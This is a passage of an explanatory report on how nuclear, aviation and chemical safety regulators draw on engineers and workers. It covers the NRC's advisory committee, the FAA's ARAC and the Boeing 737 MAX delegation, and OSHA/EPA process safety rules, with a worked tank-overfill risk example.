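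The government has kept the committee, although it dismissed its aviation security advisers. The committee had 14 members in 2017, 12 in 2023 and ten in the summer after the order, so the fall to nine is smaller than Lyman feared. The range of its work has changed more than its size. It now considers problems at operating reactors only when the commissioners ask it to. As of January 2026, they had given it two such tasks, the Palisades restart and some new kinds of reactor power increases.

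The committee still reviews new designs. In October 2026 it reported on four gas-cooled reactors planned for a Dow chemical site in Texas. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), it covered only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics". The NRC staff finished their evaluation that month.

The committee has also become less open. A separate executive order, which put the NRC's draft rules under White House review, restricts what the agency can reveal about them before publication. The NRC's *ACRS Procedures for Meetings* explains that the committee changed its procedures for subcommittee meetings in July 2025 to comply. Congress had put the committee into law partly because its advice was secret, so closing sessions on draft rules partly restores that secrecy.

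### The new limits on its work

On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule to make many of these limits permanent. It takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members. The law sets a maximum of 15 but no minimum, so the new minimum gives the committee some protection, though it would still let the NRC leave two of the current nine seats empty.

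The NRC will no longer have to send the committee any applications to extend the life of old reactors. The committee will also lose its regular reviews of safety research and its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. That power lets members raise a problem that the NRC's staff have overlooked or don't want to discuss. Members will still advise on rules that the staff propose.

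The NRC also considers emergency planning outside the plant to be beyond the scope of the committee's reviews. In 1966 the committee complained that the authorities had paid too little attention to emergency planning, and its complaint eventually led to minimum requirements for every nuclear power plant. Under the new rule, the committee could work on the subject only if the commissioners asked it to.

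Halnon said the rule reflected the committee's mission, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would focus the members' expertise "where it matters most", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC expects to save about $390,000 a year, around 7% of the committee's 2023 cost. It issued the rule without proposing it first, using a procedure meant for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. Some opposition was likely, however, because Lyman and a former NRC chairman had already criticised narrowing the committee's work.

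A future commission could reverse the rule, but Congress may soon write similar limits into law. The House passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in November 2026 (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), and the Senate has yet to act on it. Representative Diana Harshbarger said in the House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power* that the bill would direct the committee towards important safety issues in reactor design that it hasn't dealt with before. Many problems at old plants, such as worn tubes and poor maintenance, are neither new nor part of the design.

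The NRC is meanwhile losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A second opinion from former plant managers becomes more valuable if fewer NRC staff have seen a plant go wrong.

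### Codes that engineers write and the NRC makes binding

Far more engineers influence nuclear rules by writing technical codes than by sitting on the committee. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first boiler code in 1915, after a series of deadly boiler explosions. The volunteers who keep it up to date include engineers from power companies, manufacturers, inspection firms and insurers, as well as some NRC staff.

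The code's nuclear sections cover how to build parts such as reactor vessels and pipes, and how to inspect them once the plant is running. If an inspector finds a crack in a weld, the code sets out how to measure it and how large it can be before the owner has to repair it or show by calculation that it is safe to leave. An engineer who has repaired dozens of these welds can tell the code committee whether its inspection method works in a cramped, radioactive room.

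The NRC makes the code binding through 10 CFR 50.55a, a regulation that names the editions plants must follow. Unlike a European harmonised standard, the code is compulsory, and a reactor owner who wants to depart from it must ask the NRC to approve an alternative. The NRC recently simplified these requests by dropping the usual environmental assessment, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*.

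Many of the engineers who volunteer their expertise to the code work for companies that would save money if it were weaker, so the NRC doesn't adopt new editions automatically. Its staff review each edition, and the agency then publishes its proposal for public comment before making the edition law. The NRC can leave out sections it doesn't trust or add its own conditions.

### Inspections by engineers from other plants

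Practitioners also check each other's plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends each plant a team of its own staff, together with engineers and managers on loan from other companies.

A maintenance supervisor from Georgia might spend two weeks reviewing a plant in Illinois, watching technicians replace a pump and asking why they skipped a step. She knows the usual excuses from her own plant, and may take a better method back to it. The shift manager who couldn't spare 100 days a year for the federal committee could probably spare two weeks for a review.

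The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to close a plant, but it gives each one a grade that other companies' chief executives see, and a poor grade can raise the owner's insurance costs. Every company has a reason to care about the others' grades, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO keeps its reports confidential to encourage staff to speak openly, so residents near a plant can't find out what the reviewers thought of it.

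Some people also move between INPO and the regulator. Nieh worked at the NRC for more than 20 years, including as an inspector based at a plant, and then joined the power company Southern Nuclear. The company lent him to INPO before he became a commissioner, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Ho Nieh appointed NRC chairman*.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) began organising similar reviews internationally in the years after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member when three of its reactors melted down in 2011, so membership did not guarantee safety. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and began to look more closely at how plants prepare for severe accidents.

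### Britain puts the committee inside the company

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies less on detailed rules than the NRC does. The owner of a plant writes a safety case, and ONR's inspectors, many of whom used to work in the nuclear industry, decide whether it is convincing. An inspector who has written safety cases is more likely to notice a problem that the owner has glossed over.

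ONR also attaches 36 standard conditions to every site licence. One requires the company to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one independent of its operations. The company must refer certain safety matters to the committee and send ONR the minutes of its meetings.

Under the same condition, the company must give ONR each member's qualifications and previous relevant experience, and ONR can refuse an appointment. A company that appointed only lawyers and accountants would therefore have to justify its choice to an inspector. If managers intend to reject the committee's advice, they must tell ONR and give their reasons.

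## How does aviation regulation use pilots, mechanics and engineers?

Members of the main American committee for aviation rules represent organisations, such as an airline association, a pilots' union or an aircraft maker, whereas members of the nuclear committee represent only themselves. People who design, fly and repair aircraft do most of the technical work in the aviation committee's working groups. In August 2025 the government dismissed the committee's members, and the working groups lost their members too.

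The FAA also lets engineers who work for aircraft manufacturers approve parts of their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. This arrangement contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### A committee of organisations

The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC) dates from 1991. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Charter of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee*, it has at most 30 unpaid members, whom the Secretary of Transportation appoints for two-year terms. It works only on tasks that the FAA assigns, so it can't take up other dangers that its members notice. Working groups draft reports and must send them to the full committee, which votes on whether to forward them to the FAA.

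The FAA's *Current Full Committee Roster* lists 22 members, from the period before the dismissals.

| Type of organisation | Seats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Associations of companies, airports or aircraft owners | 12 | Airlines for America, Aeronautical Repair Station Association |
| Unions and union coalitions | 4 | Air Line Pilots Association, Transport Workers Union |
| Manufacturers | 3 | Boeing, Pratt & Whitney, Wisk |
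| Advocates for passengers and crash victims | 2 | FlyersRights |
| Engineering societies | 1 | SAE International |

The FAA set the number of seats for each part of the industry by counting the organisations that cover it. Businesses with many associations therefore got many seats, while passengers, who have few, got two. Boeing also had influence beyond its one seat, because it owns Wisk, a developer of self-flying air taxis, whose delegate chaired the committee.

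A practitioner can qualify for ARAC much more easily than for the EU's scientific panel on AI. When the FAA sought nominations in 2025, it asked for a short biography, a statement of which group the person would represent, and a letter of support from a company, union, association, academic or non-profit, all within two pages. It didn't ask for publications. An airline mechanic with 25 years' experience and her union's backing could have prepared an application in a weekend, though she would have been competing with the union's own officials for the seat.

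### Delegates and working engineers

Eighteen members attended each of the committee's last two meetings of 2024, in September and December. Many of them represented trade associations. Doug Carr, for example, is a senior vice president of the National Business Aviation Association, where his responsibilities include safety and security (NBAA, 2024). Sarah MacLeod is executive director of the association for repair stations, the workshops that maintain aircraft and their parts. Paul Hudson of FlyersRights is a lawyer.

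Delegates like these know the regulations well and can quickly find out how a proposal would affect hundreds of companies. MacLeod could tell the FAA that a new inspection would put small workshops out of business, while a working mechanic could explain that the part can't be reached without removing a pump, and that night-shift crews will be tempted to skip the inspection. Some delegates may once have done such work, but the roster lists their organisations, not their careers, so the counting rule can't produce a total for ARAC.

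Practitioners are easier to find in the working groups. One group advises on what pilots and mechanics must know and be able to do to earn their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC) Meeting* (2024), a packet of minutes and slides, lists 47 members of this group from outside the agency and 26 from the FAA. The outside members include people from United Airlines, two helicopter makers, an aircraft repair company, a mechanics' union and several flight schools. One is listed simply as a pilot and instructor, and another examines helicopter pilots for the FAA.

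The full committee rarely rewrites what these groups produce, but it does hear disagreements. In September 2024 it considered the future of a group that had written a standard training course for pilots of the Challenger 300, a business jet. The group wanted to close down and let the industry build on its work. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that a standards organisation should continue the work, because that would keep more experts involved and the work open to scrutiny. Most members voted to close the group, and only the flight attendants' delegate voted against.

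Neither of the pilots' two delegates attended the December meeting, though a colleague of one did, without a vote. The committee accepted five new tasks, including work on hydrogen fuel and fires after helicopter crashes. According to the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee Draft Record of Meeting* (2024), MacLeod complained that the agency's internal reviews had sometimes changed or lost the intent of the committee's recommendations, which led to badly written rules. She has an interest in seeing the industry's advice adopted as written, but the same could happen to a mechanic's advice, which has to get through a working group, a vote and the agency's lawyers before it reaches a rule.

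### Eighteen years from task to rule

One task concerned hidden failures, which safety engineers call "latent". If the high-level switch on the petrol tank stops working, nobody notices until the gauge also sticks and the tank overflows. Aircraft have many such backups, and by the early 2000s ARAC's working groups on different aircraft systems had recommended different ways to deal with latent failures.

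In 2006 the FAA asked ARAC for a consistent approach. The committee gave the task to a working group of mostly manufacturers' and regulators' specialists, and the group reported in 2010. The FAA published its proposal only in December 2022, after Congress had ordered new rules on safety assessments in response to the 737 MAX crashes. It took public comments and issued the final rule in August 2024.

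The rule requires designers of large aircraft to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. If two failures together could cause a crash, and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that another layer of protection is impractical, that the chance of the hidden failure being present is no more than 1 in 1,000, and that a crash would still be very unlikely with that failure present. A backup like the petrol tank's switch, which fails one time in a hundred, would not meet the 1 in 1,000 limit.

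The working group took about four years and the FAA took another fourteen, so practitioners were not the main cause of the delay. They also didn't see all of the FAA's material before it came out. Brian Lee of Boeing, who chaired the working group on flight tests, told ARAC that the FAA's guidance on flight controls had surprised his group. The guidance contained a new definition of the "normal flight envelope" (roughly the range of speeds and manoeuvres expected in ordinary flying) that the FAA hadn't discussed with the group and that didn't match other regulators' definitions. An FAA official said the agency was willing to keep talking.

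### Temporary committees behind closed doors

The FAA can get advice faster from an aviation rulemaking committee, a temporary body that the agency's head sets up for one subject. Its charter typically lasts two years, and an FAA official and someone from industry run it together. The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't apply to it, so the FAA doesn't have to announce its meetings or open them to the public, whereas the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC) has to meet in public and keep detailed minutes.

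The temporary committees can be more expert than ARAC. Under the FAA's May 2025 charter, *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2025), the agency chooses members for their knowledge of aviation cybersecurity. The committee must record dissenting opinions and the reasons for them, but the FAA's co-chair decides when its reports become public.

Congress's list of members for the cybersecurity committee includes aircraft makers, airlines, airports, drone companies and safety experts, but no pilots' or mechanics' unions, although pilots and mechanics had their own delegates on ARAC. Yet the committee has to consider what flight crews must be able to do if a cyberattack disrupts their navigation in the air, and how airlines should maintain protected systems. A pilot could still join the committee as a safety expert or through an airline, or be invited to join a working group.

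The FAA was still setting up temporary committees in April 2026, when its *Part 91 Passenger Carrying ARC Charter* (2026) created one on parachuting flights and other paid passenger flights in small aircraft. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC) had no members at the time.

### The dismissals of 2025

In February 2025 the Department of Transportation put all its federal advisory committees on hold, and in August it dismissed their members. The dismissals affected 25 committees, according to a document described in *Aviation and rail safety advisers dismissed over DEI and climate concerns* (Pawlyk and Acharya, 2025). They came two weeks after public hearings on the collision of a passenger jet and an army helicopter near Washington.

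A department spokesperson told NOTUS that many of the committees hadn't met for over a year and that others had made no recommendations. The spokesperson said some had been "overrun with individuals whose sole focus is their radical DEI and climate agenda" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The department said it wasn't permanently disbanding any committee and would refill them as quickly as possible.

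These reasons fit ARAC poorly. The committee met in June, September and December 2024, sent the FAA several reports that year and had planned three more meetings for 2025 before the department itself imposed a hold. Its last two meetings dealt mainly with training, icing, engines and flight tests. The topic closest to climate policy was hydrogen fuel, which the FAA brought to the committee because Congress had ordered the research. The department may have had other committees in mind, but it didn't give a separate reason for dismissing this one.

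Aviation Week's *FAA Committee ‘Refresh’ Threatens MRO Workforce Initiatives* reports that the working group on pilots' and mechanics' licences also lost its members. Those who were dismissed could apply again.

In the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee* (2025), the department asked on September 19 for nominations to ARAC by October 20. Hudson, who says he has represented passengers on the committee since 1993, had to collect letters of support to get his seat back. eTurboNews' *Trump Administration Resets FAA Safety Panel as Airline Passenger Advocates Sound Alarm* reports his warning that without the committee, secret lobbying by airlines and Boeing would become normal.

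He was campaigning for his own seat, but companies did keep working on the rules without the committee. People in the industry told Aviation Week they were privately developing ideas for the mechanics' rules. A large company or association can do that at any time, while a passenger group or a small union gains more from a public meeting where the FAA has to listen.

### What the FAA couldn't do without the committee

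Existing airworthiness standards for aircraft engines don't adequately cover electric ones, so the FAA writes "special conditions" for each new model. It told the French manufacturer Safran, for instance, to protect its engine's high-voltage wiring against electrical discharges that could start a fire. In 2024 Congress ordered the agency to update the standards by May 2027, and the FAA planned to ask ARAC for advice.

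GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in May 2026 that the FAA still hadn't assigned the task because the committee had no members. FAA officials said they intended to assign it before the deadline, once the Secretary had appointed members. But a working group could easily need more than a year, as the one on hidden failures did.

The FAA continued to certify electric aircraft after the government dismissed its outside advisers in the field, since it can assess each aircraft separately. By March 2026 it had issued special conditions for four electric engines. But it had few specialists of its own to spare, and its staff were still learning about the technology. Four of the seven manufacturers that GAO interviewed said the agency had too few experts on electric propulsion, and in July 2025 two of its certification offices together lacked eight such experts. The FAA said the shortage wasn't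 delaying any projects.

Two projects on training mechanics also stalled. The first would help military mechanics get civilian licences. ARAC accepted that task in December 2024, and an FAA manager said in September 2025 that the agency wanted to hear back from the committee before proposing a rule. The second was a study of whether teenagers who learn aircraft maintenance at an ordinary high school should be allowed to take the first written test for a mechanic's licence. Congress wanted a working group in place by May 2025, but the FAA missed that date. ARAC still had members then, although the department's hold was already in force.

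GAO's *High School Aviation Maintenance Programs* (2026) recommends that the FAA bring together a group of experts to do the study, through ARAC or in some other way. The department agreed.

By May 2026, the department had become less definite about refilling ARAC. Its officials told the auditors they didn't know "when, or if" the committee would be formed, according to a note in GAO's full report. ARAC's charter was due to expire on September 14, 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has renewed it or appointed anyone since. The department's committee on airline consumer protection did meet that month, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Aviation Consumer Protection Advisory Committee (ACPAC)* (2026), so the department hasn't stopped using advisory committees altogether.

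Meanwhile, in the summer of 2026, the FAA proposed to replace the ban on civil supersonic flight over land, and to confirm that federal rules on the working hours of pilots and flight attendants override state laws on meal and rest breaks (Crowell & Moring, *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments*, 2026). The flight attendants' union had lost its seat on ARAC, but it could still comment on the working-hours proposal until August 31.

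### Manufacturers' engineers who approve designs for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every drawing and test of a new aircraft. US law allows it to delegate some of this work to qualified people outside the agency. Some are individual engineers, and others belong to a unit inside a manufacturer. In Boeing's unit, Boeing employees check the company's designs against the regulations and, for delegated matters, approve them on the FAA's behalf.

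These engineers know the aircraft better than a visiting official could, and their work frees the FAA's staff to study whatever is new or most dangerous. Their authority is limited; for example, they can't write special conditions or grant exemptions.

The FAA doesn't delegate any certification work on electric propulsion. Three of the manufacturers that GAO interviewed called this a challenge, and two said that certification could take longer because they had to wait for FAA staff. The agency replied that it couldn't delegate this work safely until it had more experience with the technology and settled procedures for assessing it. It had learned from the 737 MAX that delegating too much is dangerous.

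### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

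In their safety analysis, Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. They therefore didn't classify the failure as catastrophic, which made it acceptable for MCAS to depend on a single sensor. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know weren't aware of the change. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

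In October 2018 a 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Mechanics had replaced its sensor the day before the crash, and investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement. On a flight that evening MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, until the pilots switched off the motor that moves the tail. Their written report for the mechanics left out important details, including the use of the switches, and the next crew didn't know the full extent of the problem. In March 2019 another faulty sensor reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

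Boeing had many practising safety engineers, and the FAA had authorised some of them to act on its behalf. One engineer asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In an early simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew of this test and did not tell the agency, according to a 2020 investigation by the House Transportation Committee.

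The transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit by November 2016. Gaps in the FAA's knowledge when it delegated the plans matter more than how many it delegated. In 2019, an international team of regulators concluded that the agency hadn't understood MCAS well enough to judge whether Boeing's assumptions were adequate, partly because the company had described the software in fragments across different documents.

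The engineers also faced pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee published, 39% of respondents in the unit said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". They depended on Boeing, the company they were checking, for their pay and promotion, unlike the outside assessors at OpenAI.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve each new member of the unit that does its delegated work at a maker of large aircraft. Before delegating work on critical design features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

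### The expert panel of 2024

The same law required a panel of experts to examine safety culture at manufacturers with their own approval units, and the panel concentrated on Boeing. Its 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers, including Airbus. One member was Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer who lectured at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and whose sister had died in the Ethiopian crash. He also represented passengers on ARAC until the dismissals.

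The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and interviewed over 250 people. Its report, published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees about safety culture. Managers had introduced formal procedures for managing safety, but many employees couldn't explain how these worked or what their own role in them was. Some weren't sure which of several systems to use to report a problem.

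Boeing had reorganised its approval unit so that engineers no longer reported to managers in the business programmes they were checking. The panel thought this was an improvement, but said that managers could still punish engineers through their salaries or layoff rankings. It also found that pilots had too little say in aircraft design, and that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors. Both problems had been among the causes of the MCAS failure.

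The panel wanted Boeing to give its engineers better protection and its pilots more influence, but it didn't recommend ending delegation. The FAA has since restored some of the company's powers. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing them is a narrower power than approving the design.

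### How the EU consults practitioners

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also consults organisations, through a Stakeholder Advisory Body made up of associations from across the industry. One member is the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions. The associations comment on the agency's plans and priorities, so they have a chance to influence which rules it works on as well as what the rules contain.

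When EASA plans a rule, it publishes terms of reference in which it explains the problem and how it intends to solve it. Its staff may write the draft themselves or work with a group of outside experts. For example, a pilots' association might nominate an airline captain for a rule on fatigue, and a manufacturer might send a flight controls specialist for a rule on stability. EASA then normally publishes the draft for comment, and later its replies. As in the United States, a mechanic who sits on no committee or expert group can send in comments.

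EASA can adopt detailed technical specifications and guidance itself. For binding regulations, it sends an opinion to the European Commission, and a committee of national governments usually votes on the Commission's text. Officials with no flying experience may therefore change a first draft that an airline captain helped write.

American and European practitioners also work on each other's rules. The association of European aerospace manufacturers had a seat on ARAC. The working group on flight tests wanted EASA's specialists to take part, but EASA withdrew from one of the group's topics and couldn't spare people to attend consistently. EASA put the ARAC working group's main recommendations on hidden failures into its specifications for large aircraft in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA did.

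## How does chemical safety regulation involve engineers and plant workers?

US law requires chemical plants to include someone who knows the process on the team that looks for its hazards. An operator can therefore affect safety decisions at her own plant without sitting on a federal committee. She has much less influence over the rules, and industry bodies write many of the technical standards that regulators apply to her employer.

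### The hazard-analysis team

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety management rule in 1992. Congress had ordered it two years earlier, after disasters that included the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, and a 1989 explosion that killed 23 people at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas. Under the rule, plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic, reactive or flammable chemicals must analyse hazards, train staff, maintain equipment, control modifications and investigate incidents.

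OSHA requires employers to consult workers and their representatives on the hazard analyses and the rest of the safety programme, and to give workers access to the finished analyses. According to the safety website EHSO, the proposed rule had no separate section on employee participation, and OSHA added one to the final version. Employers don't have to follow the advice workers give.

The team that does the analysis must have expertise in engineering and in running the process, and one member must know the method of analysis, according to Louisiana Law Blog's summary. At least one member must be an employee with experience and knowledge of the specific process being analysed. The plant must update the analysis at least every five years.

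An engineer who has worked on the unit for ten years would qualify as that employee, so a plant could comply without including an operator or a mechanic. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used stricter wording for a new study of safer technologies. The team for that study needed "at least one member who works in the process", according to J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*.

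### Overfilling a butane tank

OSHA's rule exempts most ordinary petrol tanks, because they store the liquid without pressure or refrigeration, but it covers a large pressurised tank of liquid butane at a refinery. Suppose a designer, a maintenance technician, an operator and a facilitator analyse such a tank. A pump normally fills it to 85%, which leaves room for the liquid to expand on a hot day. The facilitator asks what would happen if the tank held more liquid than that.

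The designer explains that a completely full tank leaves the butane no room to expand, so the pressure rises sharply as the butane warms. A relief valve then opens to protect the tank and releases butane, which could form a cloud and explode. The most likely cause of overfilling is a level gauge that reads too low. The drawings show two safeguards: a separate high-level alarm and a switch that shuts the inlet valve.

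The designer starts with the same figures as for the petrol tank: the gauge misleads people once in ten years, they fail to act on the alarm one time in ten, and the switch fails one time in a hundred. The result is again one overfill in 10,000 years.

The operator has done hundreds of these transfers. She points out that the alarm is set at 85%, so it sounds at the end of every normal transfer. Her shift silences it and trusts the gauge. She admits that the switch sometimes trips when the tank is half empty, which upsets the unit upstream, so people bypass it for about one transfer in ten. The technician didn't know this, because the switch works whenever he tests it.

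The alarm now gives almost no protection, and the switch is out of action about 11% of the time because of bypasses and ordinary failures. The new estimate is 0.1 × 1 × 0.11 = 0.011 times a year, or about once in 90 years. The drawings and test records were accurate, but the estimate based on them was too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

The operator could miss things too. She has never seen the tank completely full, and might assume that the relief valve is large enough. The designer can calculate whether the valve would release liquid as fast as the pump adds it.

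The team recommends a higher alarm setting, a new switch, and a supervisor's signature for every bypass. The employer must deal with the recommendations promptly and record what it did about each one. But the team will only hear about the bypass if the operator is willing to say, perhaps in front of her manager, that her shift has been breaking the rules.

### How the two regulators consult

The EPA has its own accident-prevention rule, the Risk Management Program, which also protects people who live near a plant. It covers about 11,500 facilities, including refineries, waterworks and cold stores, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*.

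OSHA and the EPA both publish proposals for comment, but their hearings differ. At an OSHA rulemaking hearing, participants can usually question each other's witnesses, so a union's safety specialist might ask a company's expert how often operators bypass a switch. At an online EPA hearing in March 2026, each speaker had three minutes. Officials could ask for clarification but would not respond to the points made, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

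Small firms are consulted earlier. If OSHA or the EPA plans a rule that would significantly affect many of them, it must first convene a panel of officials to collect advice from the firms' representatives. OSHA did this in 2016 when it was considering changes to process safety management. Those representatives can include people with operating experience, such as the owner of a small cold store who personally looks after its ammonia system, but there is no equivalent panel for workers.

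The EPA certified that its 2026 proposal didn't meet the threshold for such a panel, because it would mostly reduce costs. By its count, all but four of the 2,257 small companies affected would get some relief.

### Industry practice as a legal benchmark

OSHA requires a plant to document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" and to inspect and test the equipment according to them, as Haynes Boone's *OSHA Provides New Guidance on Good Engineering Practices* (2016) explains. OSHA itself doesn't specify pipe thickness or relief valve size.

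Engineers find these practices in documents from bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose boiler code also applies to nuclear plants. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil and gas industry's trade association, publishes standards on topics including relief valves and inspections. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, writes guidelines with specialists from its member companies. A slide presentation by SAFTENG (2015) traces OSHA's whole approach to earlier API and Center publications. Industry engineers therefore influenced both the rule's design and the standards it relies on.

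Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, OSHA doesn't tie plants to a fixed edition of a standard, so a committee of engineers can change what inspectors expect without a vote by the regulator. This lets the standard keep up with lessons from accidents. It also gives companies influence over the standard inspectors will apply to them.

Old equipment is harder to judge. The EPA expects plants to review new editions of codes regularly. If a new edition explicitly applies to existing equipment, the plant has to meet it. If it is stricter but applies only to new equipment, the plant must still work out whether its old equipment is safe, and can't rely on not having had an accident yet.

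Engineers also disagree about which documents count. *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016) sets out OSHA's policy for its inspectors. Consensus standards plainly count, but OSHA has said that other published documents may count too. In *5 Things You Should Know About OSHA's Latest PSM Interpretation*, the consultancy Kenexis praised the ideas in the Center's guideline books but objected that the books don't represent a consensus. It was worried that good suggestions could become minimum requirements that nobody had voted for.

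The regulators depend heavily on plant engineers to know which standards apply. The EPA acknowledged in its 2026 proposal that a complex site may use hundreds of codes and that the agency has no complete list of them. It does not ask even the plants in its strictest category which codes they use.

### The refinery standards after Texas City

In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit and pumped far too much flammable liquid into a tower. The level gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid poured out of a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

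The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that operators had let the level rise above the gauge's range in most earlier start-ups. The written procedure prohibited this, but managers had not resolved the conflict between the procedure and the practice. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

In 2007 the Board asked API and the United Steelworkers, the main refinery workers' union, to write two consensus standards together. One would define indicators that warn of declining safety, and the other would limit fatigue. The Board wanted the committees writing the standards to be balanced and to include government, public interest groups and scientists as well.

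The steelworkers left both committees in August 2009. They complained that industry members greatly outnumbered and could outvote them, and that the drafts were too weak to prevent another disaster like Texas City. API published the standards in 2010 under the American National Standards Institute's procedures, whose balance rule doesn't guarantee workers a share of the votes.

The standard on indicators, RP 754, has four tiers. The top two count releases of dangerous material, by severity. The third counts near misses, such as the opening of a relief valve, and the fourth covers routine work, such as whether inspections are overdue. Companies report the top two tiers publicly and use the others internally. The Board's staff objected that this put too much weight on accidents that had already happened. A refinery might have no serious release for years while its number of overdue inspections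 grew, and the public figures would not show the growth.

The Board's staff also criticised the fatigue standard, RP 755. They concluded that it hadn't come from an effective consensus process, that it too often used "should" where it needed "shall", and that its limits on working hours were looser than the research supported. It allowed up to 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts during a major maintenance shutdown. Some Texas City operators had worked about twice that many, so the standard would still have been an improvement had BP followed it. API replaced this edition in 2019.

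By leaving, the union gave up a way to make API answer its objections, because the institute's procedures require a committee to consider and respond to objections from its members. But if the steelworkers had stayed and voted against the drafts, API could have said that the workers' union had helped write them.

### The EPA's accident-prevention rule

In 2017 the EPA added requirements to its accident-prevention rule, but most never took effect, and in 2019 it withdrew or weakened several. In 2024 it restored many of them, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In February 2026 it proposed to reverse much of the 2024 version, including most of the new provisions for workers.

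| Provision for workers in the 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Consult employees on how to respond to findings from hazard analyses, audits and incident investigations | Remove |
| Let a qualified operator shut down a process that could cause a catastrophic release, and let other knowledgeable employees recommend it | Remove |
| Give employees a way to report hazards, anonymously if they wish | Remove |
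| Train employees on the plan for their participation | Remove |
| Tell employees every year where to find the plan | Keep |
| Give employees at medium-hazard processes access to hazard reviews | Keep |

The EPA argues that protecting workers is mainly OSHA's job and that its own rule should match OSHA's. It also considers the duty to consult on findings redundant, because hazard-analysis teams already include someone who knows the process.

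But the team only makes recommendations, and managers decide later what to do about them. In the butane example, a manager might raise the alarm setting but put off replacing the switch, because replacing it would mean stopping the unit. Under the 2024 rule, the manager would have had to consult employees about that decision. The EPA now says it "expects" that knowledgeable people already take part.

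The EPA also calls the operator's power to stop work redundant, since plants must already have procedures for emergency shutdowns. It said in 2024 that the provision wasn't meant to create any new authority. The law firm Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* describes the provision's removal as "particularly notable" because it empowered frontline workers to halt operations when they saw an imminent hazard. The EPA may be right that the change makes little legal difference, but an operator deciding whether to shut down a refinery unit, at great expense, might feel safer with a rule that explicitly states her authority to do so.

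The EPA repeatedly says it has no data showing that the 2024 provisions prevent accidents. It could hardly have such data yet for the worker provisions, because plants don't have to comply until May 10, 2027. California gave refinery workers similar powers in 2017, so its refineries might provide some evidence.

Another provision requires some plants to hire outside auditors after an accident. The auditor must have experience of the type of plant and process, so in practice the plant has to hire a practitioner. Members of the auditor's staff who worked on the audit may not take a job with the plant's owner for two years afterwards. The EPA has proposed either to abolish these audits or to require them only after two accidents in five years and drop the two-year ban. It says the ban discourages some of the few available process safety experts from doing audits. Conflict-of-interest rules have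 a similar effect on the nuclear safety committee.

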